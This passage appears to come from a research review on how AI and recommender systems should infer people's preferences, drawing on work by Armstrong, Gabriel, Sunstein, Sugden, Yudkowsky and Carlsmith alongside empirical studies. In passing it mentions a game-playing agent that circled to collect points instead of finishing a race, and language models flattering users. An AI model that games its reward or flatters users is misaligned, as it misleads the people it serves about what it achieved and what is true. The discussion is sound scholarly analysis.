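Armstrong's own answer is to stop defining preferences by behaviour. People constantly compare possibilities in their heads. The woman might imagine finishing a novel on Sunday, imagine another week of clips, and prefer the novel. Armstrong treats small comparisons like this, made within a person's mental model of a situation, as the basic material of preference. Combining them into a single ranking is a separate task. Two people who behave identically might have different mental models, so the theorem about behaviour doesn't apply.

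The approach still needs a normative assumption, as Armstrong accepts, because someone has to decide that these mental comparisons are what count. In an online exchange with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't unless we could also get from a snapshot of the brain to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. A brain scan might show activity whenever the woman thinks about novels, but somebody would have to say whether the activity was desire, guilt or a memory of school.

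*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that values appear only at a certain level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and that a machine trained purely to predict may describe people at a different level. The discussion that followed used health as an example. Wanting to be healthy and wanting one's organs to stay in a certain state are nearly equivalent today, but they could differ greatly for someone deciding whether to become a cyborg. One participant replied that generalising well is a central problem throughout machine learning, so better learning methods might solve this problem too, especially if the machine asks people about the cases where its interpretations disagree.

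A language model trained on what people write about one another will learn many of the assumptions they share, and it would probably interpret the woman's request correctly. But its designers still have to decide that the app should act on this interpretation rather than on its best prediction of what she will click.

Steiner goes further than Armstrong in the essay series *Reducing Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A common worry in AI safety is that a machine might learn something very close to our true values and then pursue it so hard that the small difference leads to disaster. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner questions whether humans have a fixed set of true values. Humans are physical systems, and to infer preferences from a physical system we have to choose a model of it. Steiner thinks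 we should choose the model by learning how people want others to model them.

If Steiner is right, there is no further fact about the woman's actual preferences that the designers could check their model against. Two people could agree about everything Frankfurt's unwilling addict does and feels, and still disagree about whether he "really" wants the drug, because they are using different models of him. Some models are still worse than others, because they predict badly or represent as central something that the person regards as a nuisance.

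The view is awkward because the designers have to infer how the woman wants the app to model her, so they need some model of her before they can begin. She might also want a flattering model. Suppose she asks the app to treat her as a reader, but feels bored whenever she imagines an evening with a novel. On Armstrong's view, the boredom is evidence that her description of herself is wrong. Steiner's view seems to require the designers to tell her about the mismatch and ask how she would like them to interpret it.

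## What do people want from systems that infer their preferences?

Designers who asked the woman how the app should interpret her might also wonder whether other people would answer similarly. Researchers have mostly studied this indirectly, by comparing recommendations that fit people's habits with ones that fit their ideals, asking people how an AI system should behave, and observing what people do when they know software is learning from them. Very few have let people choose between methods of inference. The results suggest that many people want to be able to overrule the software and want it to disregard some of their behaviour. It is less clear what they want it to rely on instead.

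### Ideal and actual preferences

The largest of these experiments concerns second-order desires. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people to rate news articles by how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. They used the ratings to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. They then recruited 6,488 new people, each of whom reacted to 42 posts about news articles and was recommended one of ten articles they hadn't seen. Some got the article they were predicted to most want to read, some got the one they were predicted to ideally most want to read, and a control group got one at random.

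The two sets of models sometimes picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the picks differed. They could choose the recommended article or a random one from the set of ten. Of those offered an article that fitted their actual preferences, 52% accepted it, compared with 40% of those offered an article that fitted their ideals. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. The people with the "actual" article enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But the people with the "ideal" article felt more strongly that reading it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20), and they were willing to pay 19% more per month for the service (2.19 against 1.84). They were also slightly more inclined to use it again (3.48 against 3.30).

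Khambatta and colleagues define an ideal preference as one that a person desires to hold, which makes it a second-order desire, but their question is broader than that definition. Someone might ideally want to read about personal finance because the information would be useful, without wanting to find the subject more appealing. People may also think it more respectable to feel improved by financial advice than by an article about a paternity scandal, the kind the "actual" models favoured. Nobody had to pay for the service, and each person saw only one recommendation.

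The participants never chose between the two kinds of recommender, so the experiment doesn't directly measure which procedure people prefer. Their willingness to pay suggests that many would choose the one that served their ideals. But someone could be glad to have read an article and still not want a company to guess what sort of person they would like to be.

Some evidence from longer periods suggests that people's habits are a poor guide to what is good for them. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being, and after the four weeks they used Facebook 22% less. Morewedge and colleagues conclude that part of the earlier use was habitual. The experiment didn't measure whether the users had wanted to lose the habit, so it isn't evidence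 of a second-order desire.

### What people would put in a feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Twitter's ranking favoured tweets it predicted the user would engage with. The users then rated each tweet by whether they wanted to see more like it.

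Users rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent tweets, and they rated the ranking's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small, but Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The extra time was therefore not a sign that people were seeing much more of what they said they wanted.

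These ratings measure stated preferences about content. They don't show a second-order desire, because a user can want fewer angry tweets without wanting different tastes. They don't measure procedural preferences either, although a user who asks for more tweets like this one probably expects the request to affect the ranking.

Milli and colleagues also put each user's tweets in a new order based on the ratings. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's ranking had picked. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. (There were only about 20 tweets to choose from, and few of them may have been civil tweets from opponents.)

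A much smaller study had a more encouraging result. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. Each participant picked one of three invented people, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and built an ideal news feed for that person from 15 posts. Participants tended to put trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random orderings did (an effect of about 0.67 standard deviations). The feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did.

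Kim and colleagues had participants choose feeds for invented people so that they would be less tempted to make themselves look good. The drawback is that the feeds show what participants thought someone else should see. Kim's participants kept tweets from the other side when choosing for a stranger, whereas Milli's users gave ratings that pushed such tweets out when rating for themselves. The studies differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test, but the difference is what we would expect if people choose more balanced feeds for others than for themselves.

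The study also can't show how common it is for people's stated and revealed preferences to differ, because the researchers excluded the four people who showed no gap. To test for a gap, they had people scroll through eight posts for a minute, then divide ten coins among eight other posts according to what they would like in an ideal feed. Someone had a gap if they engaged with a low-quality type of post to which they gave one coin or none. Of the 38 people who reached this test, 34 had a gap. But ten coins among eight posts is only 1.25 each, so a person who liked every post equally would have to give most of them a single coin, and could easily have counted as having a gap.

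Interview participants expressed some procedural meta-preferences. They wanted to switch between algorithms, sort posts by reliability, and set how varied their feed should be. One complained that liking a single conspiracy post had led to many similar ones. These statements clearly describe how people want software to treat their behaviour, but they come from a few people who had just spent much of an hour discussing the faults of engagement ranking with a researcher.

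Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the ones an engagement ranking would produce. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves working for the company. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable. A system that asked them to choose their own sources would have given them a feed they didn't want, even though they were clear about how they wanted the sources chosen.

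### Changing what the software learns

People sometimes try to shape what a system infers about them without telling anyone. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and asked 750 people to use it for two sessions. Before the second session, they gave each person one of three descriptions of how the software learned people's tastes. People who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly used listening time. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for the songs the software recommended.

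The researchers also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people behaved differently from the others on almost every measure, which suggests they were trying to improve their recommendations and not just to please the researchers. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did similar things in ordinary life, with some using a private browsing mode, keeping separate accounts for different moods, or ignoring songs they liked because they didn't want too many similar ones. Many others said they had no wish to manipulate the software.

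Cen and colleagues model this as a trade-off between enjoyment now and better recommendations later. Suppose the woman would get 1 point of enjoyment from a comedy clip. She expects that if she watches it, the app will fill her next three slots with clips worth 0.2 points each, and that if she skips it, the app will offer three talks worth 0.6 each. Watching gives her 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 points, and skipping gives her 0 + 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. So she skips a clip she would have enjoyed, and the app may infer that she doesn't like comedy.

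Her choice doesn't require a meta-preference, because a person who cared only about hearing or seeing better things would do the same. The experiment therefore shows that people care about the results of inference, which isn't quite the same as having a view about the method. The users who hide their tastes to avoid being pigeonholed by the software come closer to a procedural meta-preference, since they object to the inference itself.

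The behaviour is also a problem for designers who want to try a new method. If they promised that the app would ignore everything watched after eleven, the woman could watch the clip without spoiling her recommendations, and she might watch more clips like it. Her old viewing record would be a poor guide to what she would do under the new rule, because she was trying to manage her recommendations under the old one.

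### Letting a rule decide

Experiments on gambling come closest to measuring procedural meta-preferences directly. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, most of them undergraduates, whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. One rule, transitivity, would choose gamble A over C for anyone who chose A over B and B over C. Participants who turned the rule down would choose between A and C themselves. The gambles paid up to $30, and participants knew that any decision might determine their pay.

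This is a choice about inference, because the rule is used to infer what a person wants from their other choices. About 85% of participants accepted each of six standard rules. Only about 10% accepted rules that did the opposite, such as choosing C over A, so participants weren't just agreeing to whatever the researchers proposed.

The participants then chose between gambles. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had turned it down broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people where their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, and let them change either the choices or the rule. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck take the choices that people changed to fit the rule to be mistakes by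 the participants' own standards.

Later work has made this result look less general. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data. They found only two of the six rules for which people were reliably more willing to correct their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite. One was transitivity. The other was that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. Bayle and colleagues tested the second rule on 451 people online. Those who had accepted the rule and then broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule.

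In the same experiment, 78% accepted the rule, but 51% accepted its opposite, which would give them B just after they had picked A. Many of those 51% probably didn't want this. They may have misunderstood the rule, or not cared much about small gambles. Designers should be cautious about treating a click on "accept" as evidence of how someone wants a system to interpret them.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the opposite rules had made the standard ones look good by comparison, so they left the opposite rules out. They called the standard rules "choice assistants" and let people revise all their decisions, including those that broke no rule. Among the 237 people in the main analysis, acceptance ranged from 40% to 83%, depending on the rule. About a quarter of the recorded behaviour patterns were violations with a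 clear interpretation. In roughly 70% of these, people kept breaking the rule and finally rejected it. The other 30% or so looked like mistakes.

One of their examples shows why someone might want to break a sensible rule. Two gambles each offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first seems plainly better, and choosing it follows the most popular rule. But the same random number settles both gambles, and for a fifth of the numbers the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. A person who would hate to miss that €30 has a reason to take the second gamble, and the rule doesn't account for it. Deliberate violations and mistakes were about equally common for this rule, but deliberate violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for the other three.

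Accepting a rule in the abstract is therefore weak evidence that someone will accept what it does in each case. The woman might agree that the app should ignore what she watches after eleven, then be annoyed when it ignores a documentary she loved at midnight. She could decide better if the designers first showed her some cases where the rule would change her recommendations. None of these experiments measures second-order desires. They are procedural, but they concern small gambles and rules of logic, and people might not feel the same about rules for interpreting their habits.

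### Following instructions, guessing and disagreeing

People seem more willing to rely on an algorithm if they can overrule it. In an experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people in Switzerland predicted how American school students had ranked in a maths test. They could take estimates from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when the estimate was final, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

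Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and the participants were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones. Wanting control over a prediction about someone else is a preference about procedure, but it isn't about how a system infers the participants' own preferences. The loss of accuracy may also not carry over to inferred preferences, because a student's test score is a fact that the adjustment can get wrong, whereas the woman's correction to the app's picture of her is some evidence of what she wants.

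People may also differ on whether an assistant should guess when they need help or wait until they ask. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared an AI helper that people called with a button to one that worked on a timer. One participant with the button said they wanted the AI to notice when they were struggling and step in, while one with the timer would have preferred a button. Neither knew that the other version existed. These comments show that both views exist, but a few remarks can't show how common each one is, and some participants may just have wanted whatever they didn't have.

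Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed a larger survey that asked a broader question. In it, 1,500 people in 75 countries described in a few sentences how they would instruct an AI language model to behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and every other value in fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the AI to give sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views.

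Most of these answers are object-level preferences about what an AI system should be like. But people often distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do if someone asks. That is a procedural meta-preference, because it is about when an explicit instruction should replace the system's usual assumption about what people want. Coelho and Hale point out that a rater who can only pick the better of two responses can't express this preference.

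The survey was limited to English-speaking crowdworkers, who were imagining a situation and wrote 40 words on average, so Coelho and Hale treat their answers as first thoughts. Classifying the answers also took some judgment. Two people who classified them independently had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) raises the possibility that people who ask for the truth may not enjoy hearing it. It does so in connection with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them. Someone might ask for an honest assistant and then prefer the one that praises their essay. A designer who concludes that the request was only for show will sometimes be right, but a person who knows that they enjoy flattery has an especially good reason to ask an assistant not to offer it, just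 as the woman has a reason to ask the app to ignore the clips she watches at midnight.

People can also be wrong about what influences their own choices. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports an experiment on when people want an AI system to draft a message for them. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but when they responded to described situations, urgency had little influence and their choices depended on how much effort the message would take to write. Rules based on what participants said predicted their choices worse than simple rules that ignored what they said. The paper concludes that designers should give priority to behaviour over what people say. Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of evidence, because people often know what they like without knowing why.

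This experiment measures people's beliefs about their own preferences, not their second-order desires or procedural wishes. How much the results should worry a designer depends on why a user makes a request. One user may ask for drafts of urgent messages because they expect to want help with those. The experiment suggests that this expectation is often wrong, and the user might be grateful for a correction. Another user may make the same request because they want to write everything else themselves, even when it is hard work. Evidence that this user tends to accept help with difficult messages wouldn't show that the request was a mistake.

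### What a more direct test would need

Millions of people have used Spotify's button for excluding a playlist. Unlike any of these experiments, this is evidence from a real choice, made by people who had no reason to try to impress a researcher. But the number of users doesn't show how many other listeners wanted the button and never found it, or how many were happy for Spotify to count everything.

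Researchers could learn more by letting people try different methods. For example, people could spend a few weeks with a feed that learns from their late-night viewing and a few weeks with one that ignores it, then say which they want to keep. The researchers would need to describe both feeds neutrally, because few people would choose a feed called "impulsive" over one called "ideal". They could also ask separately whether people wished they had different tastes.

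## Should a system follow what people say, what they do, or what they would want on reflection?

Suppose researchers ran that trial, and the woman chose to keep the feed that ignores her late-night viewing. The app's designers would have learned something about her, but they would still have to decide what the app should follow in cases nobody has tested. What she asks for, what she usually does and what she thinks the next morning can each lead to a different recommendation.

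Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, drew up a widely used list of six things that an AI system could align with (*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, 2020). To see how they differ, suppose the woman, who has told the app she wants to read more, types "one short funny video" at midnight.

| Target | What the system does | What the app might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Play any short video with the label "funny" |
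| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Play one that suits her sense of humour, then stop |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Play one and line up ten more, because she usually keeps watching |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Show her first how long last night's "one video" lasted |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | Suggest that she go to sleep |
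| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines this | Leave out clips that humiliate strangers |

Researchers often blur these targets. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. Designers may also choose a target without noticing when they choose a learning method. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to revealed preferences, while methods that try to remove people's biases, like the program that studied trips to the doughnut shop, might count as attempts to learn informed preferences.

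### Words and habits

Following instructions keeps the person in charge and makes it easy to check whether the system did as it was told. But people rarely say everything they mean. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. Gabriel also describes an AI agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

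Following intentions avoids this, but the system then has to understand a lot about language and culture. Language models have become much better at understanding these since 2020, but they can't fix a mistaken intention, and people sometimes intend things that will harm themselves or others. A system that works faster than anyone can direct it will also meet situations its user never thought about, and it needs some way to act sensibly when there is no intention to follow.

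These faults matter less when a mistake is minor and easy to reverse. If the woman tells the app to ignore what she watches after eleven and this turns out to be a mistake, she gets a few dull recommendations and can change the setting. An instruction to move all her savings into one company's shares could do damage she can't undo.

Following behaviour is practical because a system can respond at once, without interrupting anyone to ask. Behaviour can also reveal preferences that people wouldn't think to put into words. But Gabriel points out that people rarely face emergencies, so their behaviour gives little idea of what they would want in one. He also cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result that no amount of behaviour can identify a reward function without further assumptions.

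Even if a system could identify someone's revealed preferences perfectly, it isn't clear why the system should satisfy them. Addiction or ignorance can lead people to choose things that harm them. People also have preferences about others' private lives, some of them malicious. And people adapt their preferences to what they have. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had a hard life, with few opportunities, may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone who grew up in better circumstances. A system that learned from the deprived person's choices would learn to offer them very little. Asking them what they want might not help much, since they may have lowered their stated hopes too.

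*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences (what people's choices and clicks suggest they want) are not enough, although developers still rely heavily on them.

### Informed preferences, interests and values

Following informed preferences would avoid many ordinary errors. If the woman picks a video because its title leads her to expect an interview with her favourite novelist, and the interview isn't in it, playing it doesn't serve her. But a designer can't observe what she would want if she were rational and informed. They have to filter what they do observe, and they can't tell from her behaviour which filter to use.

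Information and good reasoning don't guarantee good aims, either. On David Hume's view, a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly about how to get what they want, and still want to hurt themselves or other people. Other philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, think being rational also means having worthwhile aims. They could say it is irrational to spend your life counting blades of grass, however much you want to. This view rules out more bad aims, but people disagree about which aims are worthwhile, so Gabriel looks for something less controversial.

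He finds more agreement about well-being. Most people accept that health, security, education, friendships and some control over one's own life are good for a person. A system that promoted these wouldn't help people harm themselves. It would still need other principles, because stealing might be in someone's interest and people's interests often conflict. It would also give weight to a meta-preference, such as the woman's wish about her midnight viewing, only to the extent that respecting it was good for her, and somebody else would judge that.

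Gabriel favours values, in the form of moral principles that combine several of the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, would let people direct a system as they liked unless this harmed someone else. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for designers to use. It proposes that a person's values are the criteria they use in choosing, except those that are only a means to something else. Designers can ask people about these criteria. If the woman says she likes a story that stays with her for weeks, an app could look for such videos as well as books.

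### Approval after the fact

Another option is to let people judge the result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed such a test in their book *Nudge* (2008), writing that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains how the test is meant to work. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine, but he forgets. His doctor sends him text messages, and he is glad of them. Ted smokes and wishes he had never started. He can't bear the pictures of diseased lungs that the government puts on cigarette packets, so he quits, and he is glad too. Both men want the result before the nudge and approve of it afterwards. Sunstein thinks cases like Ted's are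 common. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. (The question began by telling them that many people believe they have one, which may have encouraged them to agree.)

A clear advantage of asking people afterwards is that they know what the result is like. After a month without clips at midnight, the woman can say whether she slept better or just missed them. But she might have judged differently beforehand. Sunstein's example is Jonathan, who likes to talk on his phone while driving until some vivid warnings change his mind. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings went against his earlier preference but match his later one, so the test's result depends on when someone asks him.

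People may also approve of whatever they get. Sunstein describes Mary, who starts with a cheap, basic health insurance plan. She likes it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world she starts with an expensive plan that covers more, and she likes that one just as much. Sunstein accepts that either plan passes the test. He suggests that in such cases we may have to investigate people's welfare directly, or find out what well-informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. The test would still rule out a plan that Mary came to hate.

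A stricter rule would require approval both before and after. This would protect the woman from designers who changed her evenings without asking and counted on her getting used to it. It matters more for a system that can shape what people like, since such a system could produce the later approval itself. The drawback is that the rule would also block changes like Jonathan's, which people are glad of only once they have happened. (In his case, the safety of other drivers is reason enough for the warnings.)

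### Is there an inner preference to recover?

The economist Robert Sugden has criticised the test for years. In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), a reply to Sunstein, he argues that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of it. One applies to people like Ted, who know they have a self-control problem. Sugden accepts the test in these cases but doubts there are many. The other interpretation appeals to latent preferences, which people are supposed to have underneath their mistakes.

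Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine this second idea in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They use "preference purification" to mean treating a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, then trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein describe the conditions required for such mistake-free choices as full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

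Sometimes this works well. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, almost everyone would call it a mistake. But Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and some money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who had already received the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. It seems irrational for this difference in presentation to double the mug's value, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

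In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Even when the delivery time was the same, they were more likely to choose something unhealthy in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. The woman's app could similarly ask her at noon, and again at midnight, to pick her videos for next Tuesday night. If the two lists differed, the inconsistency alone wouldn't justify the app's designers in calling the midnight list the mistake, because she could also remove it by giving up the noon list.

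Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification assumes each of us has an inner, perfectly rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, and that ordinary psychology interferes with this agent. They think this assumption has little basis in psychology, and they illustrate the problem with an imaginary man called Joe. At a cafeteria, Joe chooses cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is a version of Joe who has the four ideal qualities Thaler and Sunstein describe but keeps all of Joe's feelings. The cafeteria's director wants to know what SuperReasoner would choose, so that she can arrange the counter to suit Joe's latent preference.

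SuperReasoner knows how much the cake would please him and how much healthier the fruit would be, but he may still find that these facts don't make either one better overall. He also feels Joe's slight inclination towards whatever is at the front. Acting on it isn't an error of reasoning, so his choices can depend on the arrangement of the counter just as Joe's do. If we insisted that a rational person must have a fixed ranking of cake and fruit, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be strange to say that this ranking had been hidden in Joe all along.

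Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends preference purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. ("Econ" means the perfectly rational person in economics textbooks.) Beck argues that structural rationality can make sense of preference purification without an inner agent. This seems a good answer to the complaint about psychology, because we can say that someone's attitudes ought to be consistent without supposing that some part of them already is. But consistency doesn't tell us what the mug is worth, since a student could become consistent by valuing it at $3.12, $7.12 or $5 in both situations.

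*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* goes further and abandons purified preferences as a standard. It holds that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, and that we need another way to judge whether they are choosing badly.

Meta-preferences could settle some of these cases without assuming an inner agent. One of the workers might say, "Go by what I order after lunch." The worker would be deciding which of their choices should count, without necessarily revealing what they had really preferred all along. This wouldn't work for everyone, since Joe may not care which of his choices the director goes by. If he doesn't, she can arrange the counter for his health without overruling anything he wants.

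### "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated"

The most ambitious proposal for working out what people would want is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what a superintelligent AI should aim at. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B.

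This is a small step, because Fred would agree as soon as someone opened the boxes. Yudkowsky wants the AI to go much further. It would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, and it would act where these wishes agree. (How to combine different people's wishes is a separate problem.) He ends his definition by saying that our wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted".

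Two parts of this definition involve meta-preferences. One is the phrase about the people we wish we were, which concerns second-order desires. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the decision to kill Steve out of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it.

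The phrase about how we wish the extrapolation done describes a procedure. Yudkowsky explains that a person's volition should include only the desires that the person would want it to include. The AI would therefore determine whether a person wants a desire included before it determines what that person wants overall.

Suppose we could measure the strength of the woman's desires. Her desire to watch clips has a strength of 5, of which 3 comes from a craving and 2 from a love of comedy. Her desire to read has a strength of 4. A procedure that counted every desire in full would favour the clips by 5 to 4. If she wants the craving left out, the procedure would favour reading by 4 to 2. Another woman with the same desires might say that her cravings are as much a part of her as anything else, and for her the procedure would favour the clips. The two women's volitions differ only because their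 meta-preferences do. Without Yudkowsky's clause, the programmers would have to decide for both women whether cravings count.

But someone still has to decide which version of the woman to ask. The answer she gives now may rest on a misunderstanding. She might not realise, for example, that what she calls a craving is mostly loneliness. To ask a wiser version of her instead, the AI needs a way to work out what that version would say, and her answer was supposed to help decide how to do that.

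Yudkowsky acknowledged this problem, writing that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so the programmers have to supply a first procedure good enough for asking people which procedure they would prefer. That first procedure could then rewrite or replace itself. He admitted that different first procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and said he wouldn't mind as long as we ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". That isn't very reassuring, because people would need a standard of niceness that didn't come from the procedure they were judging.

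Yudkowsky was more cautious about how far anyone should trust an extrapolation. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand, he thought this might be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to make anybody eat them. He also thought that a human helper should stop when a friend would no longer readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky meant this rule for people, because their guesses about each other are unreliable and often self-serving, but it would apply equally well to a company's video app.

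The essay was never a finished design. Yudkowsky noted in it that two days of further thought had already made it obsolete.

### Which idealised self?

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether an idealised version of a person could have the authority that such proposals need. He discusses the view, closely related to David Lewis's theory of value, that what is valuable relative to a person is whatever they would value after some process of idealisation. Carlsmith finds this view attractive, partly because it explains how people can be wrong about what they value. But he worries that there are many possible processes, that they may give different answers, and that nothing seems to make one of them the right one.

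Full information is a less neutral standard than it looks, because someone who knew everything would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, but insists that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake by comparison. It is hard to say whether this imagined self has discovered something valuable or his judgment has gone wrong.

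The order in which someone learns things might also matter. Suppose a novel contains nothing false but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about this beforehand may call it brainwashing, but if they read the novel, they will think they see things more clearly. Knowing all the facts isn't enough to decide which of these opinions to trust, or how much weight to give simplicity when a simple principle conflicts with a strong intuition.

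We could let the person choose the process of reflection instead, as Yudkowsky's clause does. Carlsmith has three objections to using the person's current preferences to make this choice. First, the person may be as torn about the process as about everything else. Second, it isn't obvious why a preference about the process should overrule their other preferences, which is close to Watson's complaint about Frankfurt's levels of desire. Third, if their present choice of process can't be wrong, they lose the chance to correct it. Someone might endorse a way of reflecting, find that it would make them stop caring about their family, and reasonably conclude that the way of reflecting was flawed.

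Using the preferences people would have once idealised is no better, because we would still have to choose the process of idealisation. People might well be pleased to have gone through a process that amounted to brainwashing.

A defender can hope that most reasonable processes would lead to similar values despite their differences. This may be true, but nobody knows how to test it for processes that would take a thousand years or a brain the size of a galaxy. A more modest reply is to accept some vagueness. We can say that some people are bald without knowing exactly how few hairs that takes. Similarly, Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. If nearly all of them reject something, he has a good reason to avoid it, even if they disagree about a lot else.

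Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers. He can listen to what a wiser version of himself would say, but he still has to decide whether to follow it. This seems the most sensible reply, although it makes extrapolation a source of advice rather than a way to determine what someone wants. A person with few settled convictions might want to defer a great deal to their idealised self, while someone who is sure of what they care about has more to lose by deferring. A system that extrapolated their wishes would have to find out how far each of them wanted to defer.

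### Cool hours and hot ones

Descriptions of the ideal conditions for reflection tend to favour people who trust their calm judgment. Watson takes a person's values to be what they would say they are in a calm and honest moment. Thaler and Sunstein ask what people would choose with complete self-control. Carlsmith asks why the ideal conditions should be calm rather than heated, which can't be settled by the facts.

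People can have meta-preferences about which of their own reactions to believe. For example, two people might each be deciding whether to move abroad for a job. One lists her reasons on Sunday morning and distrusts anything she felt at the leaving party. The other's list favoured going, but he burst into tears when he saw his sister at the station, and he thinks he learned something from that reaction that the list had left out. An assistant that advised both of them according to their calm opinions would be applying her meta-preference to him, though it would probably describe this as helping him to think clearly.

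The woman may believe that she is most honest at midnight, when she isn't trying to impress anyone, or that nobody should take her seriously after eleven. The studies that ask people what they would ideally like to read don't settle this, because most people fill in surveys when fairly calm.

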